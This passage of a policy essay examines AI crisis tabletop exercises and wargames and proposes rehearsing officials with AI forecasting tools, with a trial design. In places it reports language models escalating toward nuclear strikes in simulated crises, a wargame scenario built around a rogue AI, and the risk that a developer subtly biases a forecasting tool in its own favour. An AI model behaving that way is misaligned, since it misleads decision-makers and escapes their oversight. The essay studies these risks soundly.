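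Players who lose a game in this way may come away convinced that AI races are dangerous. They might be right, but the game's rules partly lead them to that conclusion. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies race ahead and cause problems for governments unless governments act early. Their finding that companies outpaced governments in most games is therefore partly a result of the design. The players' choices within the rules are more informative. Governments were free to act early but usually reacted late, and some that took strong action on safety in early turns later shifted to other goals.

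The records of the 43 games are incomplete. Facilitators were supposed to fill in a form after each game, describing the main events and rating how prominent 11 themes had been, but they did so for only 17 games. The clients received reports on about a quarter of the games. For the study, the three main facilitators reread their notes, separately listed what they had learned, and then worked together to sort the lists into groups. All three had helped to create the game, and they had regularly compared experiences while running it. Much like the lore that Turoff recorded at the Office of Emergency Preparedness, their conclusions are the judgments of experienced people, supported by few counts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits.

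Few of the players are likely to have been senior officials. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members already worry about AI. Of the other 38 games, 19 were for university courses, training courses or student groups, and 4 were for AI companies. The list has no category for governments, although some officials may have played in the games for think tanks or in the three labelled "other".

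Players followed the online version in Google Slides and talked on Discord, a chat service. The description of the game mentions no AI assistant or forecasting tool. A team could acquire an imaginary AI that discovers software vulnerabilities, but the players planned their moves without help from a real AI.

The declared aims of Intelligence Rising are to explore possible futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The facilitators report that running the game made them much more worried that an AI race could lead to war, and more willing to accept China "winning" the race if an agreement protected the independence of Western countries. This is some evidence that a game can persuade people, although the facilitators were its creators and not its customers. ChatGPT also appeared during the four years they ran the game, and it changed many people's views without any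 game.

### Games as arguments

The results of an exercise often reach far more people than took part in it. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the course of AI, uses tabletop exercises about AI takeoff to inform its published work. *AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean and colleagues, sets out a plan in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040 and makes all AI research public. They write that the plan was informed by tabletop exercises, conversations with experts and policymakers, and their own experience at OpenAI. A game can suggest a move that planners had overlooked or a way a rival might respond, but it cannot show that the real rival would respond that way.

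The Canadian think tank CIGI and Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, held a full-day exercise in spring 2025 that also led to public advice. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* calls its findings preliminary but recommends that governments act immediately on the most challenging scenarios, which it describes as increasingly plausible. It adds that there may be little time. This advice may be sound, but discussing a scenario for a day does not make it more likely, so the advice has to rest on evidence about AI.

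News reports can blur this distinction. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reported that Intelligence Rising "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition. The designers had built a race into the game, so it could illustrate that alarm but could offer little evidence that it was justified.

The most recent examples come from AI companies. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately working through what would follow a catastrophe caused by AI. They expect a large cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water, and turns the public and politicians against the industry. OpenAI said its teams discuss a range of scenarios in "preparedness exercises" and do not regard them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

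Curi writes that the planning includes a search for worst cases but concentrates on educating members of Congress, so that the companies can influence the laws passed after a disaster. If Curi is right, the companies are preparing mainly for the political aftermath. Stopping the attack or restoring the water supply would require different exercises, which OpenAI may also run, since its statement is broad enough to cover them.

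Neither OpenAI's statement nor Curi's report describes the exercises' length, roles or results, or whether staff use AI tools during them. People at these companies presumably work with their own models every day, so they may consult them in an exercise without anyone thinking to mention it. That daily use, rather than the exercise, would make them better practised than any of RAND's players.

Sean Lawson (2026) argues in *The Day After 2* that the companies are repeating a script that has failed in cybersecurity policy for thirty years. In that script, catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only after a catastrophe unless fear of the scenario pushes it to act sooner. He adds that journalists then treat serious people's worry as evidence of the threat.

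Lawson is right that an exercise gives no evidence about how likely its scenario is. But even if warnings about cyberattacks have been exaggerated for decades, that would not show that the present ones are, because AI has changed what attackers can do. His criticism is stronger on the purpose of exercises, since one designed to alarm legislators needs a frightening story and a clear moral, while one designed to prepare engineers needs accurate details and perhaps little drama.

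### How much practice the players get

Judged by what happens in the room, the exercises serve the four purposes unequally.

| Exercise | Purposes it mainly serves | AI tool for players |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | Exploring a problem and finding gaps | None described |
| Two Moonshots, Viral Uplift and the economic games | Exploring a problem and finding gaps | None mentioned in RAND's summaries |
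| Sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France | Finding gaps, with some practice for senior officials | None mentioned in RAND's summary |
| Intelligence Rising | Exploring a problem and persuading players | None described |
| AI Futures Project's exercises | Exploring a problem | Not described in the introduction to *AI 2040* |
| Company exercises | Preparing to persuade Congress, and possibly practice | Not disclosed |

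RAND describes its own series more ambitiously. Girven calls it a way to "rehearse crisis response before the crisis arrives", and RAND says the games help people refine how they make decisions in a crisis. Players do get practice at speaking for one department, questioning an expert and agreeing on advice before time runs out. An official who has never attended such a meeting could learn a lot in two hours, though a former deputy secretary probably would not.

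A single session may also help people recognise a similar situation later, as Klein's research on fire commanders suggests. An official who has once argued about an attack of unknown origin might think sooner, in a real one, of measures that make sense whoever is responsible. This is the best argument that the sessions prepare people, but nobody has tested it.

The same mechanism could mislead players. In Robot Insurgency, the culprit is always a rogue AI, because the designers chose to emphasise loss of control. They explained that people often describe the potential danger as very large, though its form is unclear. A player who has seen only this scenario may suspect a rogue AI too readily when the real attacker is a foreign intelligence service. Similarly, British officials in Exercise Cygnus relied on their memory of a mild swine flu. RAND could reduce the risk by varying the culprit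 between sessions, which would also give players a reason to weigh the evidence in the first turn.

The players could not have practised a detailed response because no plan existed, which was one of their main complaints. A sensible programme would find the gaps first, then write the plans, then drill people in them. RAND seems to have a similar order in mind. Smith and colleagues say that future players might receive draft playbooks and criticise them. That would improve the playbooks, but the players would still need to carry out the finished versions to have practised them.

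The lack of practice is therefore understandable in a field this new, but it becomes dangerous if officials count the sessions as preparation. A minister who hears that her department has taken part in an AI crisis exercise may feel reassured, even if the department came away with only a list of things it lacked. Matt Hancock was similarly reassured by the board that was supposed to follow up Cygnus.

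### What participants did next

Nobody appears to have published a study of what players in any of these exercises did afterwards. RAND's account of its method for Robot Insurgency ends with the analysis of what people said during the exercise. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote in 2024 that an evaluation of Intelligence Rising's participants was forthcoming. The facilitators' observation that players have become more knowledgeable over the years does not show how the exercise affected them, because it compares newer players with earlier ones, and almost everyone learned more about AI in that period.

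Later behaviour would not be hard to study, at least roughly. Six months after a session, RAND could ask each official in Berlin, The Hague and Paris what had changed in their ministry, and ask to see the relevant document or budget line. Specific changes would be the most useful to check, such as whether the government had agreed on a threshold for declaring an AI crisis. If it had adopted one soon after the session, in words close to those of the discussion, that would be fairly good evidence that the exercise had helped. By comparison, South Korea's laboratory had a new coronavirus test within three weeks of its exercise.

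It would be harder to show that the exercise caused the change, since a government that invites RAND is probably already thinking about AI crises. Researchers could compare that government with similar ones that had asked for a session but not yet had one. Three countries would be too few to show much, but RAND has now run enough sessions to try the comparison with departments or agencies.

Someone also has to be responsible for acting on the findings. A research organisation that publishes a list of missing capabilities cannot order an agency to build them. Britain's health department was responsible for the 12 actions from Exercise Alice, yet it never assigned them to anyone. The European officials at least held posts from which they could take up the work themselves, whereas two-thirds of the Robot Insurgency players were analysts, who could do little except write about the findings.

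## Whether exercises could prepare leaders to use epistemic AI tools

An exercise about an AI crisis could have its players make decisions with a working forecasting tool. The main argument for this is that an AI takeoff might leave a government only a few days for some decisions, and a minister who has never used such a tool is unlikely to learn to use it well in that time. On this view, she should first use it in an exercise, where her mistakes do little harm.

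### What the tools would do

*Design sketches* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes three tools that might help. One is a forecasting tool. An official would type a question in ordinary language, such as how good British AI will be in two years. The tool would turn this into several questions with checkable answers, then estimate a probability for each using similar past cases and recent news. It would also explain how its questions might differ from what the official had in mind.

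A scenario tool would simulate the possible consequences of a decision. An official would describe a situation and a proposed action, and the tool would run the simulation hundreds of times. AI systems would play the roles of the people and organisations involved, and another would act as game master. The official would then see how often each outcome occurred and which events it depended on. A fact-finding tool would take a news story or public statement, compare it with what is known about the people behind it, and list possible explanations with the evidence for each.

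Forethought thinks basic versions of the first two are already feasible and rates current AI forecasters as comparable to strong human ones. But it warns that the AI forecasters' probabilities are not consistently reliable, and that these systems often fail to detect when a question is unlike those they handle well. Past cases are also least useful for some of the most important questions, and an AI takeoff would presumably raise many of these. Scenario tools are even harder to check, since nobody can tell before 2030 whether a scenario about 2030 was informative.

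Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) argue in *AI Tools for Existential Security* that when AI is improving quickly, a few months may decide whether a protective ability arrives before the danger it protects against. Suppose that in month 10 a forecasting tool becomes good enough to warn of a danger that will arrive in month 12. If officials need five months to approve the tool and learn to use it, they get the warning in month 15, but if preparation has cut that time to one month, they get it in month 11.

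Governments are poorly placed to make such cuts at the last minute. Vaintrob's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) points out that agencies have to buy software, train or hire staff and update sensitive systems, and in a crisis they may skip the testing. She suggests preparing emergency teams of AI experts that the government could borrow. One reader replied that anything prepared outside government would still need approval, procurement and training during the crisis, which might take as long as building it inside. The problem may be shrinking in some places. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), adoption in the US government has sped up in recent years, although a handful of large agencies account for most of the use.

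Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want important institutions to be ready to adopt useful tools quickly, but they do not mention exercises. The idea that exercises could make them ready is an inference from the evidence on hospitals, drills and military software. An exercise can expose a purchasing problem, although it cannot replace a purchasing department. A ministry that cannot get the tool onto its own computers for a planned exercise will not manage it in an emergency either.

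### Two hours with a tool that is wrong once

An exercise might bring together six officials who advise a technology minister, with her deputy as chair. They would have two hours and a forecasting tool. The organisers would warn them that the tool makes mistakes but would not say when.

The session opens with ten real questions whose answers became known too recently for the model to have learned them in training. The officials write down their own probabilities, look at the tool's and then find out what happened. The organisers also hand out the tool's record on several hundred earlier questions, since ten are too few to judge the tool by.

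The crisis then begins when an employee of an AI company tells the regulator that the company will start a far larger training run on Friday. The company's AI systems now do much of its research. The deputy minister can ask for a delay, send inspectors or wait. Before anybody opens the tool, each official writes down the chance that the run will start on Friday, and the answers range from 30% to 80%. One of them then types in the question. The tool prompts them to specify whether a small test run would count, and they decide that it would not. It gives a probability of 70%, mainly because the company has kept to seven of its last ten announced dates, and the deputy minister then sends inspectors.

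Half an hour later, three news sites report that the company has cancelled the run, and the tool lowers its forecast to 4%. This is the planted error. All three sites copied the same anonymous post, but the tool has treated them as independent. Suppose that such a report is four times as likely to appear if the company has cancelled as if it has not. The odds that the run will go ahead started at 7 to 3, so the forecast should have been:

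One report: 7/3 × 1/4 ≈ 0.58, which is a 37% chance

The tool calculated instead:

Three independent reports: 7/3 × (1/4)³ ≈ 0.036, which is a 4% chance

The deputy might reasonably recall the inspectors at 4%, but she probably should not at 37%. Anyone who opens the three reports can find the shared source in a couple of minutes.

In the last update, the company confirms that the run will go ahead and asks the government to keep this from the public. The tool can estimate how people would react to an announcement, but it can't settle what the government owes its citizens. A team that keeps asking it new versions of the question may be avoiding the decision.

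Two people who did not design the session then score each decision by what the team knew when it made it.

| Decision | What earns marks |
|---|---|
| Ask for a delay, send inspectors or wait | Estimating before opening the tool, wording the question precisely, and asking what the 70% rests on |
| Recall the inspectors or leave them | Reading the reports or telephoning the company before acting on the 4% |
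| Tell the public or keep quiet | Separating what the tool can estimate from what the deputy has to decide |

The score does not depend on how the scenario ends. A team that recalled its inspectors without checking would lose marks even if the company really had cancelled, because the same carelessness could lead to a bad outcome next time.

### Language models as players and referees

Armed forces have already used language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in many wargames. In most, the model is a player or a referee, so participants get little practice in taking its advice.

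In some studies, the AI advises no one. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame in which AI players represented two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put leading models through simulated nuclear crises. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) calls its model an adviser, but no leader receives the advice. The model reads a fixed history of nine rounds of escalation between two invented countries and chooses one action for the tenth, on a scale from doing nothing to launching nuclear weapons. Only the language of the prompt varies. Such studies may reveal a model's leanings, which a government should know before relying on it, but they cannot show whether a minister would notice those leanings.

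Officers can also play against an AI. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*, reports plans for US Marines and others to fight an AI-controlled enemy in games with drone swarms and carrier groups. A language model would help them review their play afterwards. Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that AI players can replace human ones, arguing that even a model that imitated human decisions would not capture how odd people are. That limitation matters much more for predicting a real enemy than for giving officers an opponent to practise against.

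The US Army's Command and General Staff College used a model mainly as a referee on 12 November 2025. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (2026) describes two groups of 16 officers planning a campaign in the Pacific. The officers entered their moves in a spreadsheet, and the model reported losses, fuel and new positions. They then spent 60 to 90 seconds checking each result before the next turn. The two groups completed nine turns in total in under three hours, while parallel teams without AI managed one or two. (If the groups played separately, the advantage per group was smaller than nine to two suggests.)

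The officers had received two hours of training, which covered how to overrule the model, and they overruled it repeatedly. For example, they raised the enemy's lethality when the model underestimated enemy missile salvos. In the sixth turn, the model flagged a fuel shortage that the supply planners had missed. This is encouraging because people and the model corrected each other's mistakes on the same day. But several of the article's authors taught or took part in the course, and the officers could check the model against tables of missile effects, whereas a minister has no such tables for checking a forecast about another government.

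NATO's Joint Warfare Centre tested an AI model in several roles in one experiment that November. The Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports that the model told a coherent story when it played the entire game alone, but made critical procedural errors. When it assisted human players, it explained the rules well but applied them less accurately. Its performance improved markedly because the organisers rewrote the rules in a more structured format, with no change in the players' skill.

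### Language models as advisers

Fewer trials have had people take advice from a model, and their results are less reassuring. At the US Army War College on 18 July 2025, a team of staff officers played a game about the Pacific with a system called Donovan, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) explains that the organisers, because of earlier experience, discouraged the team from using Donovan at the start. As soon as the rules allowed, the team asked it for a plan. The plan looked sound but required resources the team did not have.

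The players realised this about 30 minutes later. One of them still deferred to the system, saying, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because of the delay. Nobody had planted the error, and the team had all the information needed to find it.

In another exercise that month, Army strategists wrote American policy proposals after a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the model's first recommendation, so they evidently did not just copy it. But both they and the model failed to consider Taiwan, which the model's instructions had not mentioned. The human instructor noticed the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and two games are far too little evidence for their claim that such models cannot reason about the truly unprecedented. The anecdotes are still useful warnings about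 what to rehearse.

The staff college has tested AI as a substitute for junior staff. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes an experiment in which 14 students analysed a mission by hand in about five hours, while two students with AI agents took two hours (roughly 70 person-hours against 4). The organisers judged the AI-assisted briefing 60% equivalent to the manual one, or 90% excluding the slides that depended on maps and diagrams. The AI-assisted briefing lacked a risk assessment because the students had not told the agents to write one. A commander listening to such a briefing would have to notice that a section was missing, which is harder than spotting a wrong number.

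The US Air Force reports that AI tools helped a command staff make decisions seven times faster in a wargame in Las Vegas, according to Breaking Defense. Speed is useful if the decisions are as good as before, so the figure means little without a measure of their quality.

Advice can also slow people down. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) asked technology and regional experts to respond to an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan. When offered a hypothetical AI assistant that suggested military options, the experts immediately wanted to know how it worked and why it had made those suggestions. They also wanted to compare its advice with that of the people at the table. These were sensible questions, but most could have been answered weeks before the blockade. Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded that policymakers' earlier experience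 with such a system could determine whether it helped or harmed them, and they recommended hands-on training. Of these sources, theirs comes closest to proposing the rehearsal described above, but their judgment is drawn from one workshop in which nobody used a real tool.

### Skills that outlast a model

A minister might practise with a tool in March and find that it runs on a different model in July. GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1-class models in the staff college's experiment are now well out of date. Even models of the same generation can give different advice. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises earlier research in which five models each handled a simulated 14-day crisis by choosing among 27 options. All five were prone to sudden escalation, but the one that escalated most was also the only one that had not been trained on people's ratings of its answers.

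Some of what people learn in an exercise will therefore go out of date. The staff college's instructors want every mid-career officer to learn to build AI agents from a library of documents, to write instructions that keep a model within military doctrine, and to check and overrule its answers quickly. How officers build agents depends on the software the Army uses, and how they write instructions will change as models need less careful ones. Checking answers should last longest, since it mostly involves asking where a claim came from, whether two sources trace back to the same one, and what the answer leaves out. Knowing how to word a question so that events can settle it is also unlikely to become outdated.

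As with the replacement of Claude in Maven, users have to relearn how far to trust each new model. Each major version therefore needs a new track record, ideally from questions that were settled after its training data ended. Officials also need a short session on what has changed. If the model changes three times a year, 40-minute sessions would take two hours a year. Skills that people perform from memory fade within months, so the refreshers would be worth holding even if the models did not change.

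The objection applies most strongly to expensive, elaborate exercises built around one product. A ministry that spends a year designing a simulation for a particular model will probably finish it after the model is retired.

### Leaders who send their staff

Principals are busy, and staff often play their roles in exercises. Governments do not seem to publish attendance records for their nuclear or national exercises, so outsiders cannot tell how often leaders take part. The scattered evidence is mixed. Japan's prime minister headed the nuclear drill held five months before Fukushima, but only seven of the 50 players in RAND's Robot Insurgency sessions were or had been principals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a simulated AGI crisis in which participants took the roles of bodies such as the CIA and the State Department.

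Elected politicians sometimes take part in exercises. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) reports that members of two US House committees, along with staff, worked through a simulated crisis that included AI-backed cyberattacks. But legislators don't command the response to an attack, and one well-publicised session is weak evidence of how often presidents or ministers rehearse.

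An AI can stand in for a senior leader who is absent from an exercise. *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that the staff college used a language model as the higher headquarters in an exercise so that students had someone to report to. A model playing the minister could likewise give her staff practice in presenting a forecast, but it would not prepare the minister herself.

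The best reply is to ask less of the minister. She has to know that the tool exists, understand what a forecast of 37% means, and ask what it is based on before she acts. Her staff can log in and word the question. They could practise for the full two hours and bring her in for the last 20 minutes to hear the forecast and decide. Forethought has also proposed automated briefings that gather the relevant facts before people make decisions. A minister who received one every week on ordinary business would get some practice without attending an exercise. General Reed's morning summaries at Transportation Command worked in much the same way.

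If only staff attend, a deputy may learn in the exercise to question the tool's 4%, but in the crisis she may be unable to persuade a minister who has never seen the tool fail. Some organisations can make attendance compulsory. *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* (Wargaming Weekly, 2026) lists a news report of a new Pentagon "battlefield test" for generals. Nobody can set such a test for a head of government, so organisers will have to rely on short sessions and on advisers the leader trusts.

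### Thinking that a scenario tool might replace

A scenario tool could make exercises worse by doing the players' thinking for them. In a comment on Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*, a reader with experience of scenario planning argued that the written results are useful, if anyone reads them, but that much of the value comes from getting the right people into a room to think about the future. If software produced the scenarios, leaders might lose the skill of imagining them and might feel less close to the people who will live with their decisions. They might also consider fewer options, because people with unwritten knowledge would no longer contribute and the meeting would pick from four choices presented by the computer.

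The Army War College's Pacific game supports the last of these worries. The team took the model's first plan as its starting point and needed half an hour to get away from it. To avoid this, the six officials in the imagined session write down their estimates before they open the tool. Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to think about a problem before giving it to an AI, and to stop and work without it whenever they no longer understand the plan.

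Organisers can also use the software before the meeting. Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), by a wargaming practitioner, says that AI can run a scenario thousands of times with different starting conditions, where organisers could previously run only one or two games with people. The human players could then spend their time on the cases where the outcome depends on a difficult judgment. They would still have to argue about those cases, and the simulations might raise a possibility that none of them had considered. But thousands of runs won't help if the model shares the players' blind spots, as it did with Taiwan.

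These arrangements address the objection within a single exercise but not across a whole government. The reader noted that many British civil servants, especially senior ones, receive a fair amount of training in thinking about the future, and that a government with an automatic scenario tool might regard this training as an unnecessary expense. That seems quite likely, because a finance ministry can measure the cost of a workshop much more easily than what participants learn from it.

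### Tools that an AI developer controls

The companies that build the best forecasting tools may be the ones a government has to restrain during an AI takeoff. Suppose the deputy minister uses a tool to judge whether a training run is dangerous, and the firm that built the tool wants to start the run. Practice might make this problem worse by teaching her to rely on the firm's product.

Vaintrob warns that officials could come to depend on AI systems that someone has shaped, perhaps very subtly, to favour a particular agenda. That someone could be a government agency as well as a company. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect that whichever agency develops and owns an AI adviser will gain influence over decisions, and that the best-funded agencies, such as the Department of Defense, will develop the strongest ones. One of their experts compared having an AI at a national security meeting to having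 Henry Kissinger at the table, and junior officials may be reluctant to contradict either.

An exercise can help with the obvious cases. Organisers could include a question where the supplier has a stake in the answer and see whether anyone mentions it. They could also require a second opinion from another company's model, or from analysts who have not seen the first answer. Two models may still make the same mistake if they were trained on much the same material.

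A two-hour exercise could not reveal a subtle distortion in a tool, however good the debrief. If a tool gives a 10% chance to events that happen 20% of the time, an evaluator would need about 100 such forecasts with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting the fault. If the tool is distorted only on questions about its own developer, there may never be that many. Independent testers with access to the model should do this work, and Forethought's proposal to publish where these tools do well and badly would help them. Until that testing exists, leaders would be wise to rehearse with such tools mainly on questions in which the developer has no stake.

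### Testing practice against a talk

None of the wargame trials shows that practice makes leaders consult an AI tool when nobody reminds them. A randomised trial could test this by assigning teams either to practise with the tool for two hours or to hear a two-hour talk about it. Both groups would get the same examples and user guide, and would have the tool on their computers afterwards.

Three months later, each team would attend an exercise advertised as covering something else, such as a long power cut. The scenario would contain two or three decisions for which a forecast would be useful, but the organisers would not mention the tool. The main result would be the share of teams that used it unprompted. The organisers would have to define "use" beforehand, for example as a query whose answer someone reports to the group before it decides.

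Software logs would make it easier to count uses of a decision aid than it is in hospitals. A study of a military planning course, published in War on the Rocks, combined surveys with the supplier's record of how often people used an AI tool. Use was highest early in planning and fell later. Those who kept using the tool reported better answers, possibly because they differed from those who gave up. The trial should therefore include decisions both early and late in the exercise. A simple count of uses may make a team look well trained even if it opened the tool in the first ten minutes and then forgot it.

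The number of teams depends on how large an effect the organisers want to detect. If p₁ is the share of teams using the tool after a talk, p₂ is the share after practice and p̄ is the average of the two, each group needs

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Operating rooms offer a rough guide to the shares. Trainees in Toronto used checklists in 20% of simulated emergencies after a lecture, and teams at two hospitals with trained staff used manuals in about half of real ones. For a rise from 20% to 50%, p̄ is 35%, so

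n = [1.96 × 0.675 + 0.84 × 0.640]² ÷ 0.09 ≈ 38.5

The trial would need 39 teams in each group, or 78 altogether. An exact test, which is safer with small numbers, would need about 45 in each. Detecting smaller effects would require many more teams.

| Use after a talk | Use after practice | Teams in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 23 |
| 20% | 50% | 39 |
| 20% | 35% | 138 |
| 60% | 75% | 152 |

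The last row may be the most realistic for people who already use AI assistants every day, since many of them would open the tool without any training.

The unit of analysis is the team because one member who remembers the tool can prompt all the others, so counting each person separately would greatly overstate the sample size. At the rate of 52 sessions a year that RAND reported in 2025, the 78 surprise exercises alone would take a year and a half, and by then the model would have changed and teams would have heard about the exercises. A staff college could finish faster because it has many similar groups of officers on the same course and could test them all in one week. The results would apply to officers and perhaps to ministry staff, but extending them to a prime minister would require some guesswork.

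Counting how often teams use the tool would also not show whether it affected their decisions. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people divided a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. Some first discussed it with an AI chatbot, some with another participant and some with nobody. They preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed how they divided the money. In the trial, each team could record its intended decision before anyone opens the tool and its final decision at the end. One of the tool's forecasts should be wrong, so that the scorers can count how many teams follow a bad forecast and how many reject a good one.

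The trial would be considerably more useful with a third group of teams, which would get the tool for their ordinary work during the three months, with a short user guide but no rehearsals. If these teams used it in the surprise exercise as often as the teams that had practised, a ministry could save the cost of rehearsals. With 39 teams in each group, the trial would need 117 teams, and more to detect a small difference between the effects of practice and daily use.
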